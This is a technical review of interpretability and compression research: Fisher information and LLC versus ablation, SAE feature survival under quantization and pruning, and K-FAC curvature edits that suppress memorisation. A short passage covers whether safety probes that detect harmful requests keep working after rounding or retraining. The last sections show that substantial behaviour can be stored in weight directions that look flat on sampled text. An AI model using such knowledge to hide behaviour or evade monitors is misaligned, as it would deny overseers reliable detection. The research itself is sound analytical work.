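Ji and colleagues made the missing measurements of Fisher information in a much larger model, Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. They measured all 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs at 154 points in training. The task was to continue strings of nested brackets with the right closing bracket. They first used ablation and similar interventions to identify 26 components that perform the task, so they had an account of what those components do before measuring their Fisher information.

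At the end of training, the rank correlation between the components' LLC estimates and their zero-ablation scores was 0.64, but it was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Even the 0.64 may partly reflect component size, since the ranking includes both heads and MLPs, and an MLP has 16 times as many weights as a head.

Ji and colleagues then tested whether a component's Fisher trace and its ablation score change at the same time during training. After adjusting for the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step, the median correlation between the changes was 0.51. But a component's Fisher trace correlated almost as well with the typical ablation score across the whole model, at 0.50. When they paired it with the ablation score of a different component chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.26. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend shared across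 the whole model.

A different version of Fisher information had a median correlation of 0.98 with the ablation scores. Instead of changing the weights, Ji and colleagues multiplied the component's whole output by 1 + g and measured how sharply the predictions responded to g. The close match is expected, because setting g to −1 is zero ablation, so a small g amounts to a slight ablation. Once they controlled for this measure, the Fisher trace of the weights had almost no remaining relationship with ablation. The trace had indicated importance by reflecting how strongly the component's output affected the predictions.

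A component's sensitivity may also depend largely on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models by swapping groups of weights between different points in training, then worked out how much each group contributed to changes in a component's Fisher trace. On average, the component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier layers for 35% and the rest of the model, mostly later layers, for 44%. Late in training the Fisher traces rose, mainly because the components were getting different inputs. Changes to the components' own weights alone would usually have lowered the traces. A component could therefore come to need more precision even if its own weights stayed the same.

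Redundancy was also a problem here. The eight heads in the first layer share a role, so removing them all together did far more damage than their separate ablation scores would suggest. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of those separate scores (0.71), but had almost no correlation with the damage from removing them together (0.03). Fisher information and separate ablation agreed in this case because neither captured the redundancy.

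Ji and colleagues also question LLC estimates in large models. With the usual settings, the random walk moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size, which changed the predictions it was supposed to preserve. When they kept the weight changes small enough to preserve the predictions, curvature alone accounted for almost all of the rise in loss. So it is unclear whether the LLC adds much to Fisher information at this scale.

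### Information in a neuron's output

Some researchers use "information" for something quite different, which is how much a neuron's output reveals about the input. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, tested three measures of this kind on small image classifiers. They reduced each neuron's output to on or off and calculated its entropy (how much it varies), its mutual information with the class of the image (how much it helps to identify the class) and its selectivity (how unusual its output is for the class where it stands out most). For ten equally common digits, three imaginary neurons would score as follows, in bits:

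| The neuron is on for | Entropy | Mutual information | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half of the images | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five of the ten digits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One digit only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |

Amjad and colleagues then removed neurons one by one in order of these scores and averaged the resulting classification errors over dozens of networks. When they ranked all the neurons in a digit-reading network together, removing those with the lowest entropy or mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random. But when they ranked each layer separately, removing neurons with higher mutual information or selectivity tended to do more damage, at least in networks of rectifier units.

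The two results are compatible because all three scores tend to rise with depth. A ranking of the whole network therefore puts many first-layer neurons at the bottom, and removing them deprives every later layer of its input. Amjad and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't compare these scores across layers. The same problem could affect any precision map that ranks components from different depths.

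None of these measures captures how precisely a neuron's weights must be specified. An on-or-off output carries at most one bit, but if many images leave the neuron close to its switching point, a tiny error in its weights will flip the output. If every image leaves it far from that point, its weights can be very rough, even though its output carries just as much information.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives a similar warning about attention, based on a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in the transformer's first layer had equally concentrated attention, with an entropy of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing one had a large effect on the predictions, while removing the other had almost none.

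### Why complexity and importance can differ

A component's complexity is the amount of information needed to specify it, while its importance is the amount of damage done by removing it. Ji and colleagues separate the two with a model that has a single weight, equal to 1. The model multiplies the weight by a fixed strength s, and a change of d in the weight produces a KL divergence of ½·s²·d². If the largest acceptable divergence is 0.005, the figures are:

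| Strength s | LLC | Cost of deletion | Largest acceptable error | Bits on a fitted grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ½ | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | ½ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 10 | ½ | 50 | 0.01 | 6.6 |

The LLC is the same in every row because it counts the weights that the data determine, and the data always determine exactly one, regardless of how much it matters. The number of bits, by contrast, rises with how much deleting the weight hurts performance, as it must when the grid is scaled to the weight's size.

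A component of a language model could be simple but indispensable if it applied one rule very often. Suppose the weights of a copying head affect the loss in only 10 independent directions, so its LLC is about 5. If removing the head raises the loss by 1 on one token in 20, the average loss rises by 0.05.

A component could also be complex but dispensable if it stored many facts that rarely came up. Suppose another head has memorised 1,000 rare names, each of which depends on a separate direction in its weights, so its LLC is about 500. If each name appears once in 10 million tokens, and removing the head raises the loss on each name by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. That is a hundredth of the rise from removing the copying head, even though this head's LLC is 100 times as large.

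A practical measurement would probably not show this difference, because under any loss limit above 0.0005 the head with the names would seem to need no precision at all. LLC estimates have a similar weakness, because of the pull that keeps the random walk near the trained weights. Ji and colleagues show that, for a simple curved loss, a direction with curvature μ adds

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate, where nβ sets how strongly the loss confines the walk and γ is the strength of the pull. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 200. With those settings, a direction with a curvature of 100 adds 0.47, close to the full ½, but one with a curvature of 0.1 adds only 0.007. Their estimates therefore count mainly the directions that strongly affect the loss, which may be part of the reason why the order of the heads came out so close to the order under ablation.

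## Which internal features survive rounding

It is hard to describe what a model computes in terms of heads and neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore also study features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that each tend to match one recognisable pattern in the text, such as a mention of a place in Asia. If rounding damaged some features but not others, this might show which ones the model relies on, or what they do.

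### A fixed measuring instrument

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on a model's activity at one point, often the residual stream after a particular layer. The SAE's encoder turns the activity into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activity from that list (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*). Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength of the features, so the SAE has to represent each token's activity with a few features.

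Once trained, the encoder is a fixed formula, so it can also measure a second model. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Evan Duan ran a model over a text and recorded every feature's strength at every token, then rounded the model's weights and repeated the run with the same text and encoder. Only the weights differed, so any change in a feature came from the rounding.

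Duan scored each feature by the correlation between its strengths before and after rounding. Suppose a feature has strengths of 0, 0, 4 and 8 on four tokens. If rounding changes them to 0, 3, 3 and 6, the correlation is 0.85. If rounding changes them to 0, 0, 2 and 4, the correlation is 1, although the feature has lost half its strength. A feature "survives" if its correlation is above 0.9, is "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9, and is "damaged" below 0.5.

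The scores cover only features that are active on more than one token in 1,000, which is 5,688 of 32,768 features in one model and 7,144 of 16,384 in the other. They would therefore exclude a feature that responded only to a rare trigger.

### From 8 bits to 4

Duan tested Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which has about 30 times as many weights, on text from Wikipedia. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, which does nothing to compensate for the errors.

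| Bits | Pythia: features surviving | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71% | 27.7% | +18% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371% | 12.4% | +46% |

Rounding mostly degrades features before it destroys them. At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features had degraded, but none counted as damaged. At 4 bits, 55% counted as damaged.

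These percentages depend on the cutoff. At 6 bits, Pythia's survival rate would be 80.1% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44.4% with a cutoff of 0.95. They depend even more on the layer. The 62.4% comes from layer 4, while at layer 2 of the same rounded model, 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5. Errors build up from layer to layer, which probably explains some of the gap, but each layer also has its own autoencoder, and the two effects are hard to separate. For Gemma, Duan measured only one layer.

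### What perplexity missed

Rounding Gemma to 7 bits improved perplexity by 5.6% but degraded 18.7% of the features. Perplexity improved in all five random samples of text that Duan tried. When Duan gave the model more context for each prediction, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, by 3.5%, even though only about half of the features survived. Someone who chooses a bit-width by perplexity alone could therefore end up relying on interpretability findings that no longer describe the model.

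I would be cautious about the Gemma figures, because

 the model was performing very badly before any rounding. Its perplexity was 459, or 46 with more context. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, got a similarly poor 410 for the same model but 17.7 for a smaller Llama model, and they suspect that the short stretches of text they used were partly to blame. An improvement on such a weak baseline may say little about a model that is working properly. On Pythia, perplexity got worse at every step, along with the features.

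Gemma's output also changed more than its perplexity suggests. As its features degraded, the mean squared change in its scores for possible next tokens rose from 0.18 at 8 bits to 0.62 at 7 and 1.76 at 6. KL divergence might have detected this change without any autoencoder.

A larger study supports a milder version of the complaint about perplexity, that it understates the harm done by rounding but is still a good guide to which settings do more. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations of four models, rather than their weights, to 4 bits. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10% to 23%. The models mostly lost rare facts. A fact that none of the other three models knew was six to eight times as likely to disappear as one that they all knew.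 But in 33 of 34 comparisons between two settings for the same model, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more factual accuracy.

### Why strong features survive

Duan could predict which features would survive rounding to 6 bits using only four statistics from the unrounded model: how rarely a feature is active, its mean strength, its peak strength and the ratio of peak to mean. The predictor's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random surviving feature above a random failing one, was 0.92 on Pythia and 0.97 on Gemma. Peak strength was the most predictive single statistic. Among the quarter of features with the highest peaks, 96% survived on Pythia and 92% on Gemma, compared with 13% and 5% of the quarter with the lowest peaks.

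Duan's explanation is that rounding adds noise, and a strong signal stands out above noise that drowns a weak one. A simple model shows how this would work. Suppose a feature's strength varies from token to token with a standard deviation of S, and rounding adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of N. The correlation is then

1/√(1 + (N/S)²)

which stays above 0.9 as long as N is less than about 0.48 times S. Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error in the weights, so suppose that it doubles N too:

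| Bits | Noise N | Correlation if S = 20 | Correlation if S = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.928 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.981 | 0.781 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.928 | 0.530 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.781 | 0.298 |

The strong feature survives down to 5 bits and the weak one fails at 6, although both get the same noise. This calculation doesn't depend on what the model does with either feature. By the second-order estimate, the damage from deleting a feature is proportional to its squared strength times how sharply the loss curves as that strength changes. The strong feature has 16 times the squared strength, but if the loss curves 100 times as sharply along the weak one, the feature that fails first is the one whose deletion does about six times as much damage.

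Strength seems to be a poor guide to how sharply the loss responds. For each position in the residual stream, Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared the average size of the activity with the sensitivity of the loss. The median rank correlation was −0.05, and the 64 positions with the largest average activity typically included only about a quarter of the 64 most sensitive. These are single positions, not SAE features, but a feature's strength could easily be a poor guide to its importance too.

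Another of their tests ranked features by the absolute size of the damage, which falls mainly on the most active features. Restoring the most damaged features to their original strengths recovered most of the lost perplexity. This does not necessarily mean that fragile features are the important ones, because a strong feature can have a large absolute error and still have a high correlation. The same feature can therefore be among the "most damaged" in one study and a survivor in the other.

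The correlation score is also biased towards rare features. Suppose two features have a strength of 10 whenever they are active, and rounding adds noise of 2 only at those times. A feature active on 1% of tokens gets a correlation of 0.98, while one active on 90% gets 0.85, because a feature that is nearly always on varies little, so the same noise lowers its correlation more. Most SAE features are active on far fewer than 90% of tokens, so this bias can only partly explain why Duan found that frequently active features survived less often.

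Four statistics that contain no information about a feature's meaning predict almost perfectly whether it survives rounding, so knowing the feature's function can add little to the prediction. Researchers therefore learn little from survival that they could not already measure in the original model.

### Rounding and pruning

Duan also compared rounding with pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Pruning about 17% of the weights raised perplexity by roughly as much as 6-bit rounding did. Features ranked by damage fell in almost the same order under the two methods, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in both models.

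The features that failed under rounding also overlapped heavily with those that failed under pruning. The number of features in both sets, divided by the number in either, was 0.86 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma. The Gemma figure is lower only because pruning spoiled 61% of the features and rounding spoiled 49%. With sets of those sizes, 0.79 is the highest value possible, so practically every Gemma feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

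This suggests that fragility depends on the feature rather than the kind of damage, as the signal-to-noise explanation predicts. It does not show that rounding and deletion generally damage the same features, because pruning the smallest weights changes each one only slightly. That makes it more like mild rounding than removing a whole head.

### Do the survivors matter more?

Borobia and colleagues tested directly whether robust features matter more than fragile ones, using pruned versions of three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. They trained one autoencoder on the original model and another on the pruned model. Unlike Duan, they counted a feature as surviving if it had a counterpart in the other autoencoder that pointed in nearly the same direction and the two were each other's closest match.

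They took the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features in each model, removed them one at a time and measured the KL divergence of the next-token prediction:

| Model | Robust features | Fragile features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 3 1B, pruned | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 2B, pruned | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.497 | 0.498 |
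| Llama 3.2 1B, pruned | 0.565 | 0.566 |

The largest difference was 1.2%. Borobia and colleagues conclude that whether a feature survives does not predict how much it matters to the output.

The figures are suspiciously large. A divergence of 0.695 is about 30 times what results from shifting a 70 to 30 prediction to 60 to 40, and it supposedly comes from removing one feature out of 9,216, when only 64 are active on any token. The likely cause is the removal method. The researchers passed the model's activity through the autoencoder, set one feature to zero and fed the rebuilt activity back into the model. Even before a feature was removed, the rebuilt activity was missing 36% to 41% of the variance in the unpruned models. If they compared the result with the untouched model, as their description suggests, every measurement includes this rebuilding error, which could hide any difference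 between single features. The null result is weak evidence either way until someone subtracts the divergence caused by rebuilding alone, which would show whether a difference remains.

### The autoencoder's own instability

When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched. When they compared autoencoders trained on the original model and a lightly pruned version, 50% to 80% matched. They take this gap as proof that their method detects real effects of pruning. But they used a single random seed as the reference for these comparisons, so the autoencoders for the original and pruned models may have started from the same weights, which would make their features match better for reasons unrelated to the models.

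A shared start could also help explain their most surprising finding, that rare features survive best. With 30% of Gemma 3's weights pruned by size, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived but only 15% of the most frequent fifth. Training adjusts a feature mainly when it is active, so rare features may have stayed closer to a common starting point. Duan's frozen autoencoder avoids this problem, but Duan used only one autoencoder per layer. A different one would divide the same activity into different features, and nobody knows how much the survival rates would change.

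An autoencoder trained on the original model can rebuild a compressed model's activity well even when the compressed model is badly damaged, so its accuracy is not a safe test of damage either. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and found that autoencoders trained on the original models worked nearly as well on the pruned versions as autoencoders trained on those versions. They did not test rounding. When Borobia and colleagues pruned half the weights of Gemma 3, an existing autoencoder still missed only 2.4% of the variance, compared with 1.1% before, but the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, which means it could barely predict text.

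### Neurons and written explanations

Studies of neurons have found smaller changes, partly because they count neurons instead of following each one, so a count can stay the same even if different neurons make it up. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, examined three layers in each of several models at 4 and 8 bits. The share of neurons that are never noticeably active hardly changed. In the first layer of Phi-2, it was about 21.5% at every precision. The number of neurons with a large influence on the answer rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 at 4 bits, but fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. They counted a neuron as influential if its score was above 80% of the highest score, so a change in the highest-scoring neuron alone can shift the count.

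In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked how rounding changed the contributions of particular neurons. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits reduced its accuracy on factual questions from 63% to 60–61%, while 8-bit rounding made almost no difference. The 300 neurons that contributed most to correct answers in the original model contributed less after rounding, with most of the drop in the last layers. Some of this drop would occur even if rounding only reshuffled the contributions at random, because neurons chosen for their high scores tend to score lower when measured again under different conditions. Tracking 300 randomly chosen neurons as well would show how much of the drop was specific to the important ones.

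People also rated explanations that the models wrote for their own answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average trust rating was 3.47 out of 5 at full precision and about 3.0 after rounding. One 8-bit version of the 32-billion-weight model scored slightly higher than the original. These ratings reflect how well a model writes, which can change for many reasons besides damage to particular features.

### Why probes keep working

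A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal activity. Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes trained on the original model mostly keep working after rounding but often fail after further training. Their tolerance to rounding may be surprising if half of a model's features degrade at 6 bits. Varshney's *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) found that the median loss of AUC across 840 tests of rounding was between 0.002 and 0.006. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly found that training a 3-billion-weight Qwen model to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 0.08 to 0.10, while rounding alone caused no comparable drop.

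The signal-to-noise explanation fits this result. A probe can combine evidence from all of the model's activity, and the signal it detects may be very strong. In a small Qwen model, Varshney found that the average activity for harmful requests differed from the average for harmless ones by 33 to 61 times the typical spread along a single dimension. Only very large rounding noise would hide a difference of that size.

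AUC can make a probe look better than it is because it depends only on how the probe ranks examples. In an artificial test, Varshney shifted all of a probe's scores by the same amount. The AUC didn't change, but accuracy at the original threshold fell from 73.5% to 55%. Duan's feature correlations also stay the same when a feature is uniformly shifted or weakened.

Varshney also measured whether rounding changes the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. The cosine similarity between the original and rounded models' directions was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. Varshney then estimated the direction twice within the 4-bit model, from separate halves of the examples, to check whether 0.965 was unusually low. The similarity between those estimates averaged 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the lower figure. Rounding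 to 4 bits turned the direction by about 15 degrees, but a probe using the original direction would still pick up about 96% of the signal.

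## What high- and low-curvature weight directions store

The direction a probe reads in a model's activity combines many neurons. A direction in weight space similarly combines many weights, which change together in fixed proportions. Researchers have recently sorted these weight directions by curvature and tested what a model loses when they removed the flattest ones.

### Why use directions

In an earlier example, two weights of 10.06 and 10.04 acted on the same input with opposite signs. If the input is 1 and the loss is half the squared change in their combined contribution, each weight has a curvature of 1, but we can't tell from those two values how the loss responds when both weights move together. Raising both by the same amount leaves the result unchanged, so that direction has a curvature of 0. Moving them by the same amount in opposite directions changes the result twice as much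 as moving only one, and that direction has a curvature of 2.

These two directions are the eigenvectors of the pair's Hessian, and their curvatures are its eigenvalues. Errors along different eigenvectors don't interact, so the total damage is the sum of the damage each one does. Like the features in the previous section, a direction can span several neurons.

### K-FAC

A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has 1.6 quadrillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces it with two much smaller matrices:

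- A holds the average product of every pair of inputs.
- G holds the average product of every pair of output gradients, which are the slopes of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs.

The Fisher entry for two weights is then roughly the entry in A for their inputs times the entry in G for their outputs. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from A and one from G, gives a direction in weight space whose curvature is the product of their eigenvalues.

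Suppose a matrix has two inputs that usually rise and fall together, each with an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.8. The eigenvectors of A are the sum of the inputs, with an eigenvalue of 1.8, and their difference, with 0.2. If the two output gradients are unrelated and have average squares of 2 and 0.5, the four directions have these curvatures:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
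| Sum of inputs | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Difference of inputs | 0.4 | 0.1 |

K-FAC ignores interactions between layers. It also assumes that inputs and gradients are statistically independent, but *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that this is untrue in practice.

### Removing the flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to look for memorised text in OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They collected statistics from about 20 million tokens and drew the outputs from the model's own predictions, so they estimated the true Fisher rather than the empirical one.

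The edit rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of K-FAC directions, keeps directions in order of curvature, highest first, until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero. In the small example, the top direction alone has 72% of the curvature, so the edit would delete the other three. In the 7-billion-weight model, the edit was applied to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, out of 32 layers.

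They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that is given a list of texts to forget and learns which weights to switch off. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no data and ranks a matrix's directions by how strongly they amplify their input. The table shows how often each model reproduced memorised text exactly. For training text, the model received 64 tokens and had to produce the next 48. For famous quotations, it had to produce the last 8 tokens.

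| 7-billion-weight model | Training text | Quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet had trained on similar training text but not on the quotations, and it did much worse on them than the K-FAC edit. The K-FAC edit didn't need a list of texts to forget, although Merullo and colleagues used known memorised text to choose which layers to edit and how strongly.

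At this size, SVD did about as well without measuring curvature, which makes it less clear that curvature is responsible. Merullo and colleagues suggest that SVD's directions may line up with the high-curvature ones, but they did not test this. K-FAC had a clearer lead in the 1-billion-weight model, where it reduced recitation of quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for SVD. It also did better in an image classifier that had memorised random labels for 10% of its training images. After the K-FAC edit, the classifier gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images, compared with 58.9% after SVD and 10.5% before either edit.

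None of the methods fully erased the memorised text. When the researchers changed the position of the prompts, the K-FAC model's average exact match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

### From recitation to logic

The K-FAC edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
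| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model's accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one example, it wrote out the same reasoning as the original model, word for word, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on a test of true-or-false logic rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

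Accuracy fell most on less common facts. It dropped by 78% for questions about who runs a company but barely changed for questions about a country's largest city. The ordering of facts by frequency is rough, because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier model with different training data.

Before the edit, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly each task's activity lay along the flat directions. Arithmetic resembled memorised text, and questions with a source text did not. This matched the damage the edit later caused. The match is evidence that curvature relates to function, but it doesn't show what the flat directions compute. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorised its sums or calculates them with precise machinery that it uses for few other texts.

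Goodfire's plain-language account of its research, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, acknowledges that the edit can be heavy-handed. One reason may be that the edit ranks directions by curvature alone. The increase in loss from deleting a direction also depends on how much of the matrix lies along it. Similarly, the saliency measure in Optimal Brain Damage multiplies curvature by the squared weight. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an independent project to reproduce the work, proposes adding this factor but has not reported any results.

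### Sharp alone, flat on average

Earlier research had associated memorised examples with high curvature, so it seems odd to find them in flat directions. The difference is that the earlier studies measured the loss on one example at a time, while K-FAC averages over many. Suppose a model has one direction that all of 1,000 texts use and another that it uses only to recite one of them:

| | Shared direction | Direction for one memorised text |
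|---|---|---|
| Curvature on a text that uses it | 1 | 100 |
| Average curvature over 1,000 texts | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rise in loss on that text from an error of 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Rise in average loss from an error of 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

The memorised text is 100 times as sensitive to an error in its own direction, but the average loss is only a tenth as sensitive. A method that allocates bits by average loss would therefore treat this direction as tolerant of precision loss, even though reciting the text requires precision.

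Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues give the same explanation in general form in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026). The Fisher matrix is an average over examples, so the curvature of a direction that only one example uses shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset, while the contributions of examples that share a direction add up.

The explanation holds only if different memories use different weight directions. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) cites evidence that memorised examples correspond to separate directions of the Hessian, but cautions that word-for-word memorisation in language models may involve other mechanisms.

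The evidence for sharpness on single examples also has a gap, because much of it concerns changes to the input instead of the weights. For example, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compared image generators trained on 10,240 pictures each. Two trained on faces had memorisation scores of about 23% and 40%, while two trained on more varied images scored close to zero. The loss curved more sharply for the faces, but this curvature was measured with respect to the input image.

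### Why memorising heads are still complex

Wang and colleagues found that attention heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher LLCs. This is compatible with memories lying in flat directions, because the LLC is a total for the whole head, while K-FAC ranks directions one at a time.

Suppose the model in the example has memorised all 1,000 texts, each in its own direction. Each of these directions has an average curvature of 0.1 and ranks below the shared direction. But the LLC counts ½ for each direction that the data determine, so the memories contribute 500 and the shared direction only ½. With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, each memory would add only about 0.007 to the estimate, but together they would add 7.4, compared with 0.07 for the shared direction.

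Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of single examples largely cancel when averaged. But Fisher information is never negative, so averaging can dilute these directions, not cancel them. This is why many flat directions can still add up to a complex component.

The two findings are therefore compatible, but nobody has tested them together. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads, while Merullo and colleagues edited only MLPs. Applying K-FAC to the heads Wang and colleagues studied would test this directly. The memorising heads should have many directions of low but nonzero curvature, and the induction heads should have few. Attention seems to contribute to recitation in larger models, since *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant heads suppresses recitation in Pythia and GPT-2-XL.

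### A replication in small networks

Bernstein and colleagues repeated the experiment on small networks, where they could calculate each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy on the photographs was close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the photographs from the noise images in this way.

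In another test, the researchers gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they calculated the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images alone, the sharpest directions favoured the correct labels. When they included the mislabelled images, the separation weakened in a late layer and disappeared for the network as a whole.

They also measured how many images contribute to each direction's curvature. The photographs dominated the sharpest directions and the noise images dominated the flattest, as the explanation predicts. But correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportions throughout. This may be because a mislabelled photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, so the network processes it mostly with shared directions.

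The method can also remove useful knowledge. In a simplified mathematical model, Bernstein and colleagues show that a real pattern with a weak enough signal mixes with the noise in the same flat directions, so an edit removes both.

Findings also differ on which layers matter most for memorisation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found that the lower layers of Pythia models are the most involved, whereas Merullo and colleagues got their best results from editing late layers. An edit may work best in layers where it does little other harm, even if much of the memory is in other layers.

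### Whether other damage has the same effect

Arithmetic and rare facts might simply be fragile under any kind of damage. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight language models in seven ways, including adding random noise, deleting random weights, pruning and rounding. Within each model, 16 short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. The order under pruning and rounding correlated with the order under random damage at 0.875. Facts with rare answers failed first, and arithmetic became more fragile with each extra number in a sum.

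Wang and Bagci could partly predict this order from the undamaged model's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. A little noise can change an answer with a small margin, so the spectrum from recitation to logic could largely reflect differences in margin.

They did not test the K-FAC edit, though, and BalancedSubnet provides some evidence that this edit does more than generic damage. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, but left GSM8K accuracy at 61.0%, compared with 44.7% after the K-FAC edit. It is an imperfect control because its training also protects performance on ordinary text. A better control would remove random directions until perplexity rose as much as it did with the K-FAC edit, then compare performance on the same tasks.

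The order of failure also varies, and long tasks such as writing code did not keep a consistent place in it. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found that knowledge of obscure subjects sometimes survives best. When a method removed 5% of a model, the model lost 19.1% of the facts about obscure subjects but 38% to 40% of the others, though a second dataset did not show the same pattern. Wang and Bagci attribute such results to sorting facts by how well known the question's subject is, when what matters is how common the answer is.

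### Putting new behaviour in flat directions

If processing general text barely depends on the flat directions, developers can store new behaviour there with little effect on the model's other abilities. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) used this to change facts in language models, removing the high-curvature part of each training step. The models' other abilities fell by less than 1% on average.

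*CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 256 web texts to find the flat directions of Gemma-3-1B, then trained the model on mathematics while confining every weight change to those directions.

| Gemma-3-1B | GSM8K | Factual questions (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary training | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| Training in flat directions only | 36.9% | 32.5% |

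The model learned as much mathematics as with ordinary training and forgot far fewer facts. On the larger Llama-2-7B, mixing general text into the training data worked slightly better on both tests.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to make a model forget chosen facts by changing its weights along flat directions, or along the same number of sharp or random ones. Changing the weights along flat directions caused more forgetting without harming other abilities. With the sharp or random directions, even the largest training steps caused less forgetting, and they harmed those other abilities.

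These experiments show that a substantial behaviour can fit in weight directions that seem unimportant when measured on general text. The damage to arithmetic in OLMo-2 suggests that ordinary training sometimes puts behaviours in such directions, though these experiments don't show that it does.

### How the choice of text decides what looks unimportant

Whether a direction looks flat depends on the text used to measure it. If a behaviour appears in one text out of 10,000, a random sample of 256 texts has a 2.5% chance of including it. If the sample misses it, a direction that serves only this behaviour will appear completely flat.

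Compression has the same weakness. *Frequency Matters* (2026) argues that samples of around 128 texts tend to miss the weights that handle rare sequences, so compression removes them. The variety of the whole sample, measured by its entropy, predicted the compressed model's performance much better than the number of rare words did, which was not a significant predictor. Adding rare words is therefore not a reliable remedy.

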